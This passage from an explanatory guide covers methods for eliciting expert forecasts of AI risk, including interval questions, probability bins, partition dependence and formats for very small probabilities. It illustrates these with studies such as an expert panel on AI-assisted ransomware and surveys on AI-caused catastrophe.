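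A three-point question asks for a best guess as well as the two bounds. Many organisers ask for the bounds first, because an expert who has already given a best guess of 2029 may anchor on it. In *Overconfidence in Estimation*, Block and Harper tested whether anchoring explains overconfidence by showing some participants another person's estimate. Those participants' estimates followed the number they saw, but anchoring did not always produce overconfidence. Asking for the bounds first is an easy precaution, but there is little reason to expect it to remove overconfidence.

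### The four-step question

The organiser sets the confidence level in a three-point question, but the expert chooses it in a *four-step question*. She gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and her best guess, then says how confident she is that the truth lies between the bounds. Her confidence level shows how she interpreted "plausible", which has no exact meaning.

In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) tested the method on specialists in their own fields. In two studies, 21 and 24 epidemiologists and public health experts predicted rates of infectious disease. In a third, 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Across the three studies, the experts' 80% intervals contained the true value 68.1% of the time, which is overconfidence of 11.9 points (95% confidence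 interval 3.5 to 20.3).

That is much better than the hit rates in earlier research, but that research had different participants and questions. Comparing formats within the same study is more informative. In the two studies that allowed this, the four-step question reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations more than the three-point question did. The confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true advantage could be large or close to zero.

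Research on format dependence suggests that the improvement occurs because an expert who states her confidence is judging an interval rather than producing one. On the sampling account, this helps only if she thinks of new examples. If she took her bounds from three remembered cases and judges the interval against the same three, all of them will fall inside it and she will report 100% confidence. An organiser could therefore ask her for cases that would fall outside the interval before asking how confident she is. Hearing other experts' evidence between two rounds of estimates may also help her think of new examples.

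### Rescaling to a common level

Experts who answer a four-step question will choose different confidence levels, so the analyst usually converts their intervals to a common one. Suppose an expert is forecasting the share of novices who will complete a set of laboratory tasks with AI help. Her best guess is 30%, her bounds are 20% and 50%, and she is 60% confident in them. The analyst wants an 80% interval, so he multiplies each bound's distance from the best guess by 80/60, or 4/3:

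- Lower bound: 30 − (10 × 4/3) ≈ 17%
- Upper bound: 30 + (20 × 4/3) ≈ 57%

The rescaled interval is about 17% to 57%, and the upper side remains twice as long as the lower.

This calculation assumes that an interval's width grows in direct proportion to the confidence in it, which is exactly right if the expert spreads her probability evenly over the whole range of possible values. Most beliefs give less probability to values further from the best guess, so each extra point of confidence requires more width than the last. With a bell curve, going from 60% to 80% confidence multiplies the width by about 1.52, whereas the linear method multiplies it by 1.33. If the expert's probability follows a bell curve on each side of her best guess, the larger factor gives an interval of about 15% to 60%, and the linear method's "80%" interval would contain only about 74% of her probability. If she had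 stated 95% confidence, the analyst would have had to shrink the interval to reach 80%, and the linear method would have left it too wide.

An analyst also can't tell from the four-step question how the remaining probability divides between the two sides. Her 60% confidence leaves 40% outside the bounds, but she hasn't said how much of it lies below 20% and how much above 50%. An analyst who treats the rescaled bounds as her 10% and 90% quantiles is assuming an even split.

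Near 0 or 1, linear rescaling can produce impossible bounds. For example, rescaling an interval of 1% to 10% around a best guess of 4% from 50% to 80% confidence multiplies the distances from the best guess by 1.6, which puts the lower bound at −0.8%. Similarly, a best guess of 96% with bounds of 90% and 99% gives an upper bound of 100.8%. The analyst can cut the interval off at 0 or 1, but this leaves the faulty assumption in place and hides its effect. The analyst could instead rescale the logarithm of the odds, which has no upper or lower limit. In the 4% example, this gives an interval of about 0.4% to 17%, with an upper bound about three percentage points above the linear method's 13.6%. This method also assumes a particular shape for the forecaster's distribution.

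Rescaling also assumes that the expert's stated confidence is accurate. If her 60% intervals contain the truth only 45% of the time, an interval stretched from them will also be too narrow. The psychologist Jon Baron, quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), regards overconfidence as a psychological problem and doubts that any mathematical correction will fix it consistently, though he thinks changing how people are asked might help a lot. Clemen and Lichtendahl are more optimistic about correction. In *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence* (2002), they propose a Bayesian model that estimates an expert's overconfidence, which requires a record of how the experts' past intervals turned out.

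### Bounds around the probability of a single event

The 30% in the example is a share of people, so a trial could show that the true figure was 25% or 60%. The same answer is harder to interpret as the probability that a model will cross a threshold by the end of 2028. The outcome will be 1 if the model crosses it and 0 if it doesn't. Both values fall outside the interval of 20% to 50%, so neither could show that the interval contained the truth.

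In *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) recommend that when a probability can be read as a frequency, the question should be worded that way and the bounds treated as quantiles. For a one-off event, they would still ask for bounds, because this makes experts think about how things could turn out otherwise, but they would use only the best estimate in the analysis. They describe the idea that asking for bounds improves the best estimate as a sensible intuition that researchers have not tested enough. An analyst who follows this advice would not rescale the 20% and 50% for the 2028 question.

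### Nine experts on an AI-assisted ransomware attack

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, used four-step questions in a study of cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025). Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part. The study followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2017) explain in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*. The experts answered alone, discussed their reasons in an online workshop and then answered again.

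The panel considered one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business. The experts estimated the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack. They gave each estimate for five levels of AI ability, each defined by the hardest task that an AI could solve on a cybersecurity benchmark. With ten factors to estimate, each expert gave 50 sets of answers and wrote a rationale for each set. To limit the work, the researchers did not ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI.

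Murray and colleagues tested whether experts gave wider intervals when their views were unusual. For each expert, they correlated the width of the interval with the distance between the best guess and the group's mean. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. Some experts were consistently less definite when they disagreed with the group, while others were about as definite either way.

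These correlations do not measure calibration, as the researchers acknowledge, because the whole panel could be wrong. An expert who disagrees with eight colleagues and is right does not need a wide interval. The calculation also used the raw distance between the bounds, without adjusting for the expert's stated confidence. Bounds given at 50% confidence imply much more uncertainty than the same bounds given at 95%, but this measure treats them alike.

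The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. As the benchmark tasks became harder, disagreement about quantities grew, while disagreement about probabilities stayed roughly level. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1. Estimates of 50% and 90% differ by less than a factor of two, whereas one expert can expect 100 attackers and another 10,000. Because the model multiplies its factors, a hundredfold disagreement about attackers becomes a hundredfold disagreement about total harm. An organiser with little time for discussion should probably spend it on the quantities.

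Some answers suggested misunderstanding or fatigue. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was only a third of the baseline for attackers without it. Another expert gave identical estimates for every task linked to one factor, even though harder tasks should imply greater ability. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They also compared the human panel with language models acting as simulated experts.

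They fitted a curve to each expert's answers instead of rescaling them linearly. For probabilities, they used a family of curves limited to values between 0 and 1, and for quantities, a family limited to values of 0 or more. Their companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), treats the best guess as the *mode*, the most likely value. For quantities, the mean of the fitted curve is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a and b are its ends and m is the mode. If the curve for the number of attackers runs from 10 to 130 with a mode of 20, the mean is about 37, nearly twice the best guess. An analyst who multiplied the best guesses together would underestimate the expected harm whenever experts think surprises are more likely to be bad than good.

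### Comparing experts who choose their own confidence

One objection to the four-step question is that experts' intervals can't be compared if they choose their own confidence levels. Suppose a second expert agrees that 30% of novices will complete the tasks, but gives bounds of 15% and 60% with 90% confidence. Her range is wider than the first expert's 20% to 50%, but she is also much more confident in it. Linear rescaling to 80% confidence gives both experts the same interval, about 17% to 57%. If we instead assume that probability falls off in a bell shape on each side of the best estimate, the second expert's interval becomes about 18% to 53%, and the first expert's becomes 15% to 60%. Whether the two are equally uncertain therefore depends on the shape of their probability distributions, which neither expert stated.

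The objection is correct, but fixing the confidence level doesn't make experts' intervals comparable either. When two experts are asked for 80% intervals, one's may contain the true value 40% of the time and the other's 70%. The four-step question at least records how confident each expert is in the range she had in mind. Analysts can also check calibration without rescaling the intervals. If an expert's average confidence over 20 intervals is 70%, about 14 of them should contain the true value if she is well calibrated.

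The comparison is least reliable when the rescaling is large, because converting a 50% interval to a 90% interval depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. An organiser can reduce the problem by showing each expert her rescaled interval and asking whether she accepts it as her 80% range. The first expert might look at 17% to 57%, decide that 60% is still quite possible, and widen the interval. This gives her another chance to judge a range instead of producing one, and her answer replaces the analyst's assumption.

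## Probability bins

With probability bins, an expert spreads 100% across a set of ranges, which shows how her probability falls with distance from her best guess. An analyst who rescales an interval has to assume that pattern. With bins, the analyst can work out an interval at any confidence level and only has to assume how probability is distributed within each bin. But the organiser has to choose the bins, and that choice affects the answers.

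### Ways of filling the bins

The simplest procedure is to have the expert type a percentage for each bin. *Lay understanding of probability distributions* (Goldstein and Rothschild, 2014) traces this method to a 1976 example by Kabus about future interest rates. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has used a similar method for decades to survey economists about inflation.

In the *roulette method*, the expert stacks chips on a grid with one column per bin. If she has 20 chips, each stands for 5%. MATCH's *Uncertainty Elicitation Tool*, a free online version, lets the organiser choose the number of bins and the height of the grid, then fits a smooth curve to the chips so that the expert can check it. It also requires a lower and an upper limit. According to its instructions, the range should be small but certain to contain the quantity, which is difficult to achieve when the quantity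 is the date of an event that may never happen.

A *graphical distribution builder* works the same way but with more markers, usually 100, so each represents 1%. The total is always 100%, but the steps are still too coarse for rare catastrophes.

In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) returned to typed percentages and added a rule for turning them into an interval. They call the result *subjective probability interval estimates*. The analyst starts with the most probable bin and keeps adding the more probable neighbour until the total reaches the desired level, taking only part of the last bin if necessary. The expert forecasting the laboratory trial put 40% on 2030–2034, 20% each on 2028 and 2029, and 10% on each of the two end bins. For an 80% interval, the analyst starts with 2030–2034, then adds 2029 and 2028. This gives an interval from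 the end of 2027 to the end of 2034, the same interval she gave when asked directly.

### Drawing a distribution or stating its quantiles

Goldstein and Rothschild tested how well people can express a distribution they have just seen. They showed 619 online participants 100 numbers between 1 and 10, each for 0.6 seconds, and asked what another 100 draws from the same source would look like. One group placed 100 virtual balls in ten bins. Another stated seven quantiles, answering questions such as what value the 90th ball would have if all 100 were lined up from smallest to largest.

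The group using bins was much more accurate. Quantiles calculated from their drawings were off by 0.94 on average, versus 2.09 for stated quantiles. About 82% of the numbers fell within the 80% ranges from the drawings, but only 48% fell within the ranges from stated quantiles. Roughly 60% of the people who stated quantiles gave values in an impossible order. Even after the researchers removed these people, the average individual error among the rest was 26% larger than with bins.

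This seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that quantile questions rank forecasters more reliably than bins do. But Goldstein and Rothschild showed everyone the same 100 draws and supplied one bin for each possible number, so their experiment mainly measured how well people could report what they had seen. People forecasting when AI will cross a capability threshold have no such sample to report, and the possible dates don't divide as neatly into bins.

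### Wider intervals without more doubt

Haran and colleagues compared 90% intervals calculated from bins with 90% intervals that people stated directly. These are the shares that contained the true value:

| Question | Stated directly | From bins |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington, DC, a month ahead | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 54% | 77% |

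The intervals from bins did better because they were generally wider, not because they were better centred. For the presidents, they averaged 36 years, compared with 18 for the stated intervals. The bins may also have hinted at the answer. In the Washington experiment, every set of bins was centred on about 35°F, and the actual temperatures were between 31°F and 40°F. Such hints can't be the whole explanation, since the presidents' elections were spread across the century and bins still helped.

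Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, raise the more serious objection that people may feel obliged to put some probability in most of the bins, even those they consider impossible. This would widen the interval without making them any less confident. To test this, Hu and Simmons asked people for a best guess, had some fill in bins, and then measured everyone's confidence in the same way.

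In one of their ten experiments, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Their predictions came within five points of the result 38% of the time, but on average they estimated the chance of this at about 60%. Fans who had filled in bins gave estimates about four percentage points higher than those who had not. Across the ten experiments, filling in bins sometimes made no difference but usually raised confidence, apparently because it reinforced what people already believed. Bins still produced wider 90% intervals in most of the experiments that allowed the comparison.

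Bins can therefore still help an analyst who needs a range that contains the truth more often. But the organiser shouldn't expect bins to make experts more doubtful, or treat the extra width as evidence that they have.

### Partition dependence

If people put a few per cent in a bin merely because it is there, their answers will depend on how many bins there are. Fox and Clemen (2005) call this *partition dependence* in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*. They suggest that people start by giving every bin an equal share and then don't adjust far enough towards what they believe. In five studies, they found the bias for both separate events and continuous quantities. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

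*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* describes the bias with a linear model, which we can write as:

report = w × belief + (1 − w) × the event's share of the bins

The weight w is 1 for someone whom the bins don't influence and 0 for someone who simply divides 100% equally. Suppose an expert believes there is a 30% chance that an AI system will cross a capability threshold by the end of 2028, and that her w is 0.7. Three organisers ask her about it with different bins:

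| Bins | Share covering the period to end-2028 | Her report |
|---|---|---|
| By end-2028; later or never | 1 of 2 | 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 50% = 36% |
| By end-2028; 2029–2031; 2032–2035; later or never | 1 of 4 | 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 25% = 28.5% |
| Each half of 2027; each half of 2028; later or never | 4 of 5 | 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 80% = 45% |

Her belief is the same each time, but her reports differ by up to 16.5 points.

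An ordinary yes-or-no question, which has two bins, isn't neutral either, because wording alone can suggest a set of bins. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication study, discusses questions about whether Sunday will be the hottest day of the week. Someone who thinks of Sunday as either hotter or not hotter may start from a probability of one half, while someone who compares it with each of the other six days may start from one seventh.

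Eyting and Schmidt (2020), in *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, found that the position of the bins can strongly affect estimates. They showed 45 people a screen with 225 dots and asked them to estimate the number by dividing 100% probability among four ranges. Moving the ranges up by 50 dots raised the average estimate by about 40. It would have risen by 50 if people had ignored the numbers on the ranges. The method somewhat exaggerates the effect, because the researchers placed each range's probability at its midpoint, even for people whose estimates lay far out in an open-ended range.

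### Choosing bins for capability dates

Organisers often want narrow bins for the next few years, when safeguards may be needed soonest, and wide ones after that. Under the model, this shifts forecasts towards earlier dates, because people respond to the number of bins, not the number of years in each. The expert forecasting the laboratory trial had five bins, three of them covering the period up to the end of 2029. With a w of 0.7, her 50% for that period becomes 53%, and her 40% for the single bin 2030–2034 becomes 34%.

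The last bin has to be open-ended, which leaves the analyst with little information about anyone who expects a late date. If an expert puts 60% on "later or never", her median date is somewhere in that bin, or she may not have one. Haran and colleagues could treat an open-ended temperature bin as ten degrees wide, but "after 2034" has no natural width. The organiser can start the last bin late enough that few experts will put half their probability there, and ask those who do for a further breakdown.

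Splitting "later or never" in two distinguishes experts who expect a long delay from those who doubt the event will happen at all. But the extra bin also raises the total probability reported for those outcomes. The expert's 10% for "later or never" becomes 13% when it is one bin of five and 17% when it is two of six. Asking beforehand whether the event will ever happen isn't clearly better, because that question has only two bins. Someone who gives "never" a 5% chance would report 8.5% if it were one of six bins, but 18.5% if it were one of two. The distortion is smaller for experts with firm views, whose w should be closer to 1.

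Fast progress can also make bins obsolete. OpenAI's public position on whether Astra met the company's Critical cyber threshold, for example, changed in less than four weeks. Bins a year wide can't distinguish a crossing next month from one in eleven months. Under the model, bins also understate urgency, because an expert who is 90% sure that the threshold will be crossed in the first of five periods reports only 69%. When most of a panel's probability lands in the first bin, the organiser should divide that bin and ask again.

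A badly chosen range can exclude the actual outcome. Haran and colleagues describe an online calculator from the American mortgage company Freddie Mac that accepted only house-price growth between 0% and 100%, although prices had by then fallen by as much as 12% a year.

### The 272-expert Delphi study

In a *Delphi study*, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study conducted with 272 experts between September and November 2025. Its most prominent result was that the experts gave 18 of the 24 kinds of AI risk studied at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years.

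For each risk in their area of expertise, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) instead of giving likelihood and severity separately. They did this once assuming that current practices continue and once assuming "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risk. The reported chance of catastrophe is the average number of points on the top level. If every expert had divided the points equally, the reported chance would have been 20% for each of the 24 risks.

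With a w of 0.7, an expert who thinks catastrophe is impossible still reports 6%, and a report of 10% corresponds to a belief of only 5.7%. With a w of 0.9, the same 10% report corresponds to a belief of 8.9%. The effect is much smaller for the highest-rated risks because their averages are close to 20%. Dangerous capabilities scored 21.5% and weapons and cyberattacks 21.0%, and neither would change by much more than a point. The scale matters more for risks near 10%, which determine whether the count is 18 or lower, and still more for the finding that all 24 risks stayed above 5% with pragmatic efforts. Experts could produce those averages while believing some of the catastrophes were very unlikely.

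No one knows the value of w for this panel, because every expert saw the same five levels. It may be close to 1, since the experts rated only subjects they knew. If w is the same for all the risks, partition dependence makes the differences between them smaller but doesn't change their order, so pragmatic efforts may reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than the reported figures suggest.

The definition of "catastrophic" also affects the result. A risk qualifies if it causes more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage in areas such as privacy and democracy. These thresholds are very different. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. Losses of $20 billion a year would reach $100 billion over the five years. The change left a gap between "severe"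 losses, which end at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones, so an expert who expects a $50 billion loss has no level to choose.

An average above 10% does not mean that most of the experts gave at least 10%. If four fifths of a panel said 2% and the rest said 50%, the average would be 11.6%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. They describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, and warn that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across it. The study is better evidence of which risks worry specialists most than of how likely each catastrophe is.

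### Reducing the effect of the bins

An organiser can measure partition dependence by randomly splitting a panel in half and giving each half different bins. Suppose one half sees the four bins in the table above and reports an average of 28.5% for the period to the end of 2028, while the other half sees the five bins and reports 45%. The reports differ by 16.5 points and the equal shares (25% and 80%) differ by 55, so 1 − w is 16.5 ÷ 55 = 0.3. The analyst can then recover the average belief from either group. For the second group, the calculation is (45 − 0.3 × 80) ÷ 0.7 = 30%.

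This correction is too crude to apply to individual experts. With four bins and a w of 0.7, the formula implies that no one would report less than 7.5% for any bin. But people do enter zero, which the formula would turn into a negative probability. The correction also magnifies random differences between the two groups. With a panel of ten, it is safer to report both results and treat the gap between them as a sign of how unsettled the experts' views are.

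Recruiting specialists should help, because Fox and Clemen found that knowledge weakens the bias. The organiser can also ask for quantiles first and set the bin edges at the panel's median answers for 25%, 50% and 75%. A typical member then believes each of the four bins has a probability of about 25%, so a pull towards equal shares barely changes her answer. But the same pull moves the answer of anyone with an unusual view towards the group's, and the organiser may need to hear that view most.

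Another option is to avoid bins. Eyting and Schmidt asked people what number they would give if guessing too low were penalized three times as heavily as guessing too high. The best answer is the 75% quantile, since 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75, and reversing the penalties gives the 25% quantile. They compared this method with bins among 282 participants on five tasks, and neither was better on all of them. Bins gave more accurate answers when people estimated the number of dots, but the method without bins generally improved more when participants received a strong hint about the answer. The researchers suggest that preset ranges help people who know little and hinder those who know more. An AI panel whose members have seen different evidence is closer to the second group.

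If the organiser does use bins, the software can add up each expert's answers and show her the running total. An expert who has put 10%, 10%, 10% and 15% on the four half-years to the end of 2028 may not realise that she has forecast a 45% chance of a crossing by then. If she meant 30%, she can correct her answers. The experiments described here didn't test this step, but it takes a few seconds per question and uses the expert's own judgment instead of an assumed value of w.

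## Very small probabilities

Percentages become awkward near zero, where many forecasts of catastrophic misuse lie. The expert who saw a 30% chance of a crossing and a 1% chance that it would lead to a catastrophe arrived at 0.3%. On a slider that moves in whole percentage points, she has to choose either 0%, which rules out the catastrophe, or 1%, which is more than three times her estimate.

A forecaster who can type decimals still has to distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%. The two feel much the same and are only 0.09 percentage points apart. But for a catastrophe that would kill 800 million people, the expected number of deaths is 800,000 at 0.1% and 80,000 at 0.01%.

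People also use low percentages loosely. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes an earlier US survey in which the most common estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was about 1%, though the median was about 15%. Some of those who answered 1% may have meant one in a hundred, and others "almost certainly not". Some people even offer 15% as reassurance. In an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, recalls a journalist asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her own figure. She said she had to be an optimist, and put it at about 15%.

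This matters more because good forecasters do seem able to tell small probabilities apart. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) found in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that rounding 888,328 geopolitical forecasts into a few broad categories made them less accurate. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. However, the questions all resolved soon enough to score, so the results provide little evidence about risks of one in a million.

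### One survey, two questionnaires

The most striking evidence on format comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Superforecasters are generalists selected for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments.

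The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US. The first questionnaire asked them for percentages. Their median forecasts were 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both were between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures.

The institute then gave the same group a second questionnaire, which began with ten events and their odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk. The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. These are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower, respectively, than the percentage answers.

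In a third version of the survey question, Williams and the institute report, the median respondent expected humanity to go extinct in the year 2500. If we treat that as a 50% date and assume the same risk every year, the chance of extinction by 2100 is about 11%. Some respondents probably imagined a disaster and named a year, so 11% is no better an estimate than the other two. But it is hard to believe that people who expect extinction by 2500 also think its chance this century is 1 in 15 million.

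### The examples and the odds scale

The second questionnaire added the examples and replaced percentages with odds. It also repeated a question that people had already answered, which may have suggested that their first answer was wrong. The results therefore can't show how much of the drop came from each change.

According to Karger, the institute later ran a follow-up with a different set of examples that left out the lowest ones, and several respondents then chose the lowest number still on the list. So the examples affected the answers of at least these respondents. Karger thinks they may be badly calibrated, or they may be trying to convey that they think the risk is very low. If the second explanation is right, "1 in 10 million" means "as unlikely as anything you have shown me", and an analyst who multiplies it by a death toll is wrongly treating it as a numerical estimate.

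The effect of the odds scale on its own is unknown. One commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that people associate odds with lotteries and percentages with events like elections, so 0.1% sounds low while "1 in a thousand" sounds high. To isolate the scale's effect, an organiser could randomly assign people to four groups, using percentages or odds, with or without examples. In the percentage group with examples, the lightning example would appear as 0.0003%. If the examples cause most of the effect, the two groups that see them should give similar answers despite using different scales.

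The institute had not run the test on experts or superforecasters when Karger gave the interview in September 2024. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters were more fluent with probabilities. A smaller effect seems likely, but even one a thousand times weaker, dividing the experts' answers by 750 instead of 750,000, would reduce their 6% to 0.008%. No one has yet measured this uncertainty in the experts' percentages.

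### Small conditional probabilities in an expert panel

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public in regular waves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026. One question concerned a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Respondents forecast it separately for two scenarios. With slow progress, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. With rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. These are the median expert's probabilities:

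| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That fits 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is 12.5-fold. The 2030 ratio is sensitive to rounding, and 1% is a common number to round to. If the typical expert's actual belief for the rapid scenario was between 0.5% and 1.5%, the ratio could be anywhere from 6 to 19.

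The institute's summary gives the results as percentages but does not describe the answer scale. The median of 0.08% shows that respondents could give answers below 1%. The summary also does not state whether respondents saw examples of rare events, which could matter a great deal if experts react to such examples even somewhat as the public did.

All six figures are conditional, so none is the panel's overall probability of a catastrophe. Suppose an expert agrees with the medians for 2030, gives rapid progress a 25% chance and, to keep the sum simple, gives slow progress the other 75%. Her overall probability by 2030 is 0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 0.08% = 0.31%, and more than four fifths of it comes from the rapid scenario. If she had entered 0.008% for slow progress, the total would fall only to 0.26%, but if she had entered 0.8%, it would rise to 0.85%. Careless rounding therefore distorts the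 total more here when it is upwards.

The severity of the event affects the forecasts even more than the scenario does. When the same panel forecast a smaller harm, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median probability was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Severity also helps explain why the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues produced much higher five-year figures. Its "catastrophic" level began at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, whereas the panel's catastrophe would kill more than 800 million people.

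### Comparison with reference events

A *reference event* is a rare event with a fairly well-known probability, which a forecaster can compare with the risk in question. Karger demonstrated the method on Rodriguez during the interview. He asked her how likely a person in the US is to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. He told her the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that fatal stings were probably more common and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000.

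This is only one person's answer to one question, but the example raised Rodriguez's estimate and brought it close to the truth, whereas respondents in the public survey gave far lower estimates when shown examples. Rodriguez could also compare the causes of the two kinds of death, which gave her a reason to change her estimate. Respondents can't compare lightning with an AI-assisted pandemic in this way, so they may take only the size of the number from the example.

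Some reference events are closer to the subject. ScienceAlert reports an estimate by Jean-Marc Salotti, based on impacts on the Moon, that an extinction-level asteroid has about a 1-in-300-million chance of hitting Earth in the next century. The public's median of 1 in 30 million for AI is only about ten times higher. An organiser could ask the respondent whether she really thinks AI is only about ten times as likely as an asteroid to end humanity this century. She may well say yes, but the question will have made her consider the ratio.

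When small probabilities are compared, the outcome and the time period have to match. The survey's 1 in 300,000 was the chance of dying from lightning over a lifetime. *The Improbability Scale*, which proposes a new way to express small probabilities, gives a similar figure, about 1 in 250,000, for being struck in a single year. A forecaster who confuses the two may give a plausible number for the wrong event.

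A related method asks people to picture a group and count the cases, but it works poorly for rare events. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a medical project in which researchers asked specialists to imagine 100 patients with cancer of the oesophagus and certain other characteristics, and to estimate how many would show a further feature. The disease is uncommon in the Netherlands, and the specialists found such a group very hard or impossible to picture. AI experts would have even less to picture, since nobody has seen a case of the catastrophe. The medical specialists were also uncomfortable with a plain line marked 0, 0.5 and 1, on which they tended to space their marks in a visually pleasing way.

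### Logarithmic scales

On an ordinary line from 0% to 100%, everything below 1% occupies a hundredth of the length. A logarithmic scale gives each tenfold change the same amount of space. *The Improbability Scale* defines the value of an event with probability p as −log₁₀(p), so a certain event scores 0 and every extra point makes an event ten times less likely:

| Probability | Odds | Scale value |
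|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 20 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 2.0 |
| 0.08% | 1 in 1,250 | 3.1 |
| 0.0000067% | 1 in 15 million | 7.2 |

The proposal includes familiar events as landmarks on its scale. Rolling a seven with two dice scores 0.8, and winning the Powerball lottery scores 8.1. Higher scores mean lower probabilities, which could cause mistakes. The proposal doesn't test whether people forecast better with the scale.

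A logarithmic slider makes 0.1% and 0.01% easy to distinguish, but the organiser has to choose its lowest value. The midpoint is 1 in 1,000 if the slider runs from certainty to one in a million, and 1 in 10,000 if it runs to one in 100 million. People who have no clear view and settle near the middle would therefore give answers ten times lower on the longer slider, much as people using probability bins drift towards giving each bin an equal share. The slider also can't include zero, so it needs a separate box for "impossible".

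The scale also affects how large a disagreement looks. During the tournament, the AI experts' median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap more than halved in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6. The ratio fell from 12 to about 8, and on a logarithmic scale the gap shrank by only 17%. An organiser who wants to know whether a debate brought forecasts closer together should choose in advance the measure that matters for the decision.

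### Extreme quantiles and intermediate steps

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a plan for better forecasting tournaments, starts from an older psychological finding that people give tiny probabilities too much weight when a question draws attention to them and otherwise ignore them. One remedy it proposes is a fixed-probability question, such as which death toll has a 25%, 1% or 0.1% chance of occurring. Forecasters then don't have to estimate a tiny probability, but they do have to imagine a 1-in-1,000 outcome, and volunteers in Zhu and colleagues' surveys made mistakes even with the 5% and 95% quantiles.

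The plan also recommends breaking an event into a tree of conditional steps, so that each probability stays in a range people can estimate. If a catastrophe requires three steps and each has a 10% chance once the previous one has happened, its probability is 1 in 1,000, but the expert only has to estimate 10% chances. The panel's two progress scenarios are a short tree of this kind. Errors in the estimates for each step also multiply, which is a serious problem for safety cases.

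Trees make it easier to find contradictions. The plan gives the example of a forecaster who thinks war is less likely over the next three years than in one of those years alone. Checking for contradictions doesn't require knowing outcomes, so it works even when nobody can measure accuracy. But forecasts that don't contradict each other can still be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

Nobody has yet shown which of these formats is best for catastrophic risks. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute included finding better ways to elicit low-probability forecasts among its five topics for future research. A year later, Karger described a large experiment led by Pavel Atanasov in which some formats were producing more accurate low-probability forecasts than others. Karger did not name the better formats, and he warned that the result might not hold up because it came from only a few hundred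 people. The institute's four forum posts from July to November 2025 covered other work, including biosecurity and the short-term accuracy of the tournament's forecasts.

For now, an organiser could let each expert answer in the form she prefers and have the software display the number as both a percentage and odds. An expert who types 0.1% would see "1 in 1,000" beside it and could correct it if that isn't what she meant. The organiser should show her reference events only after her first answer, then ask again and keep both answers to see whether her estimate changed.

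### Why accuracy can hardly be scored

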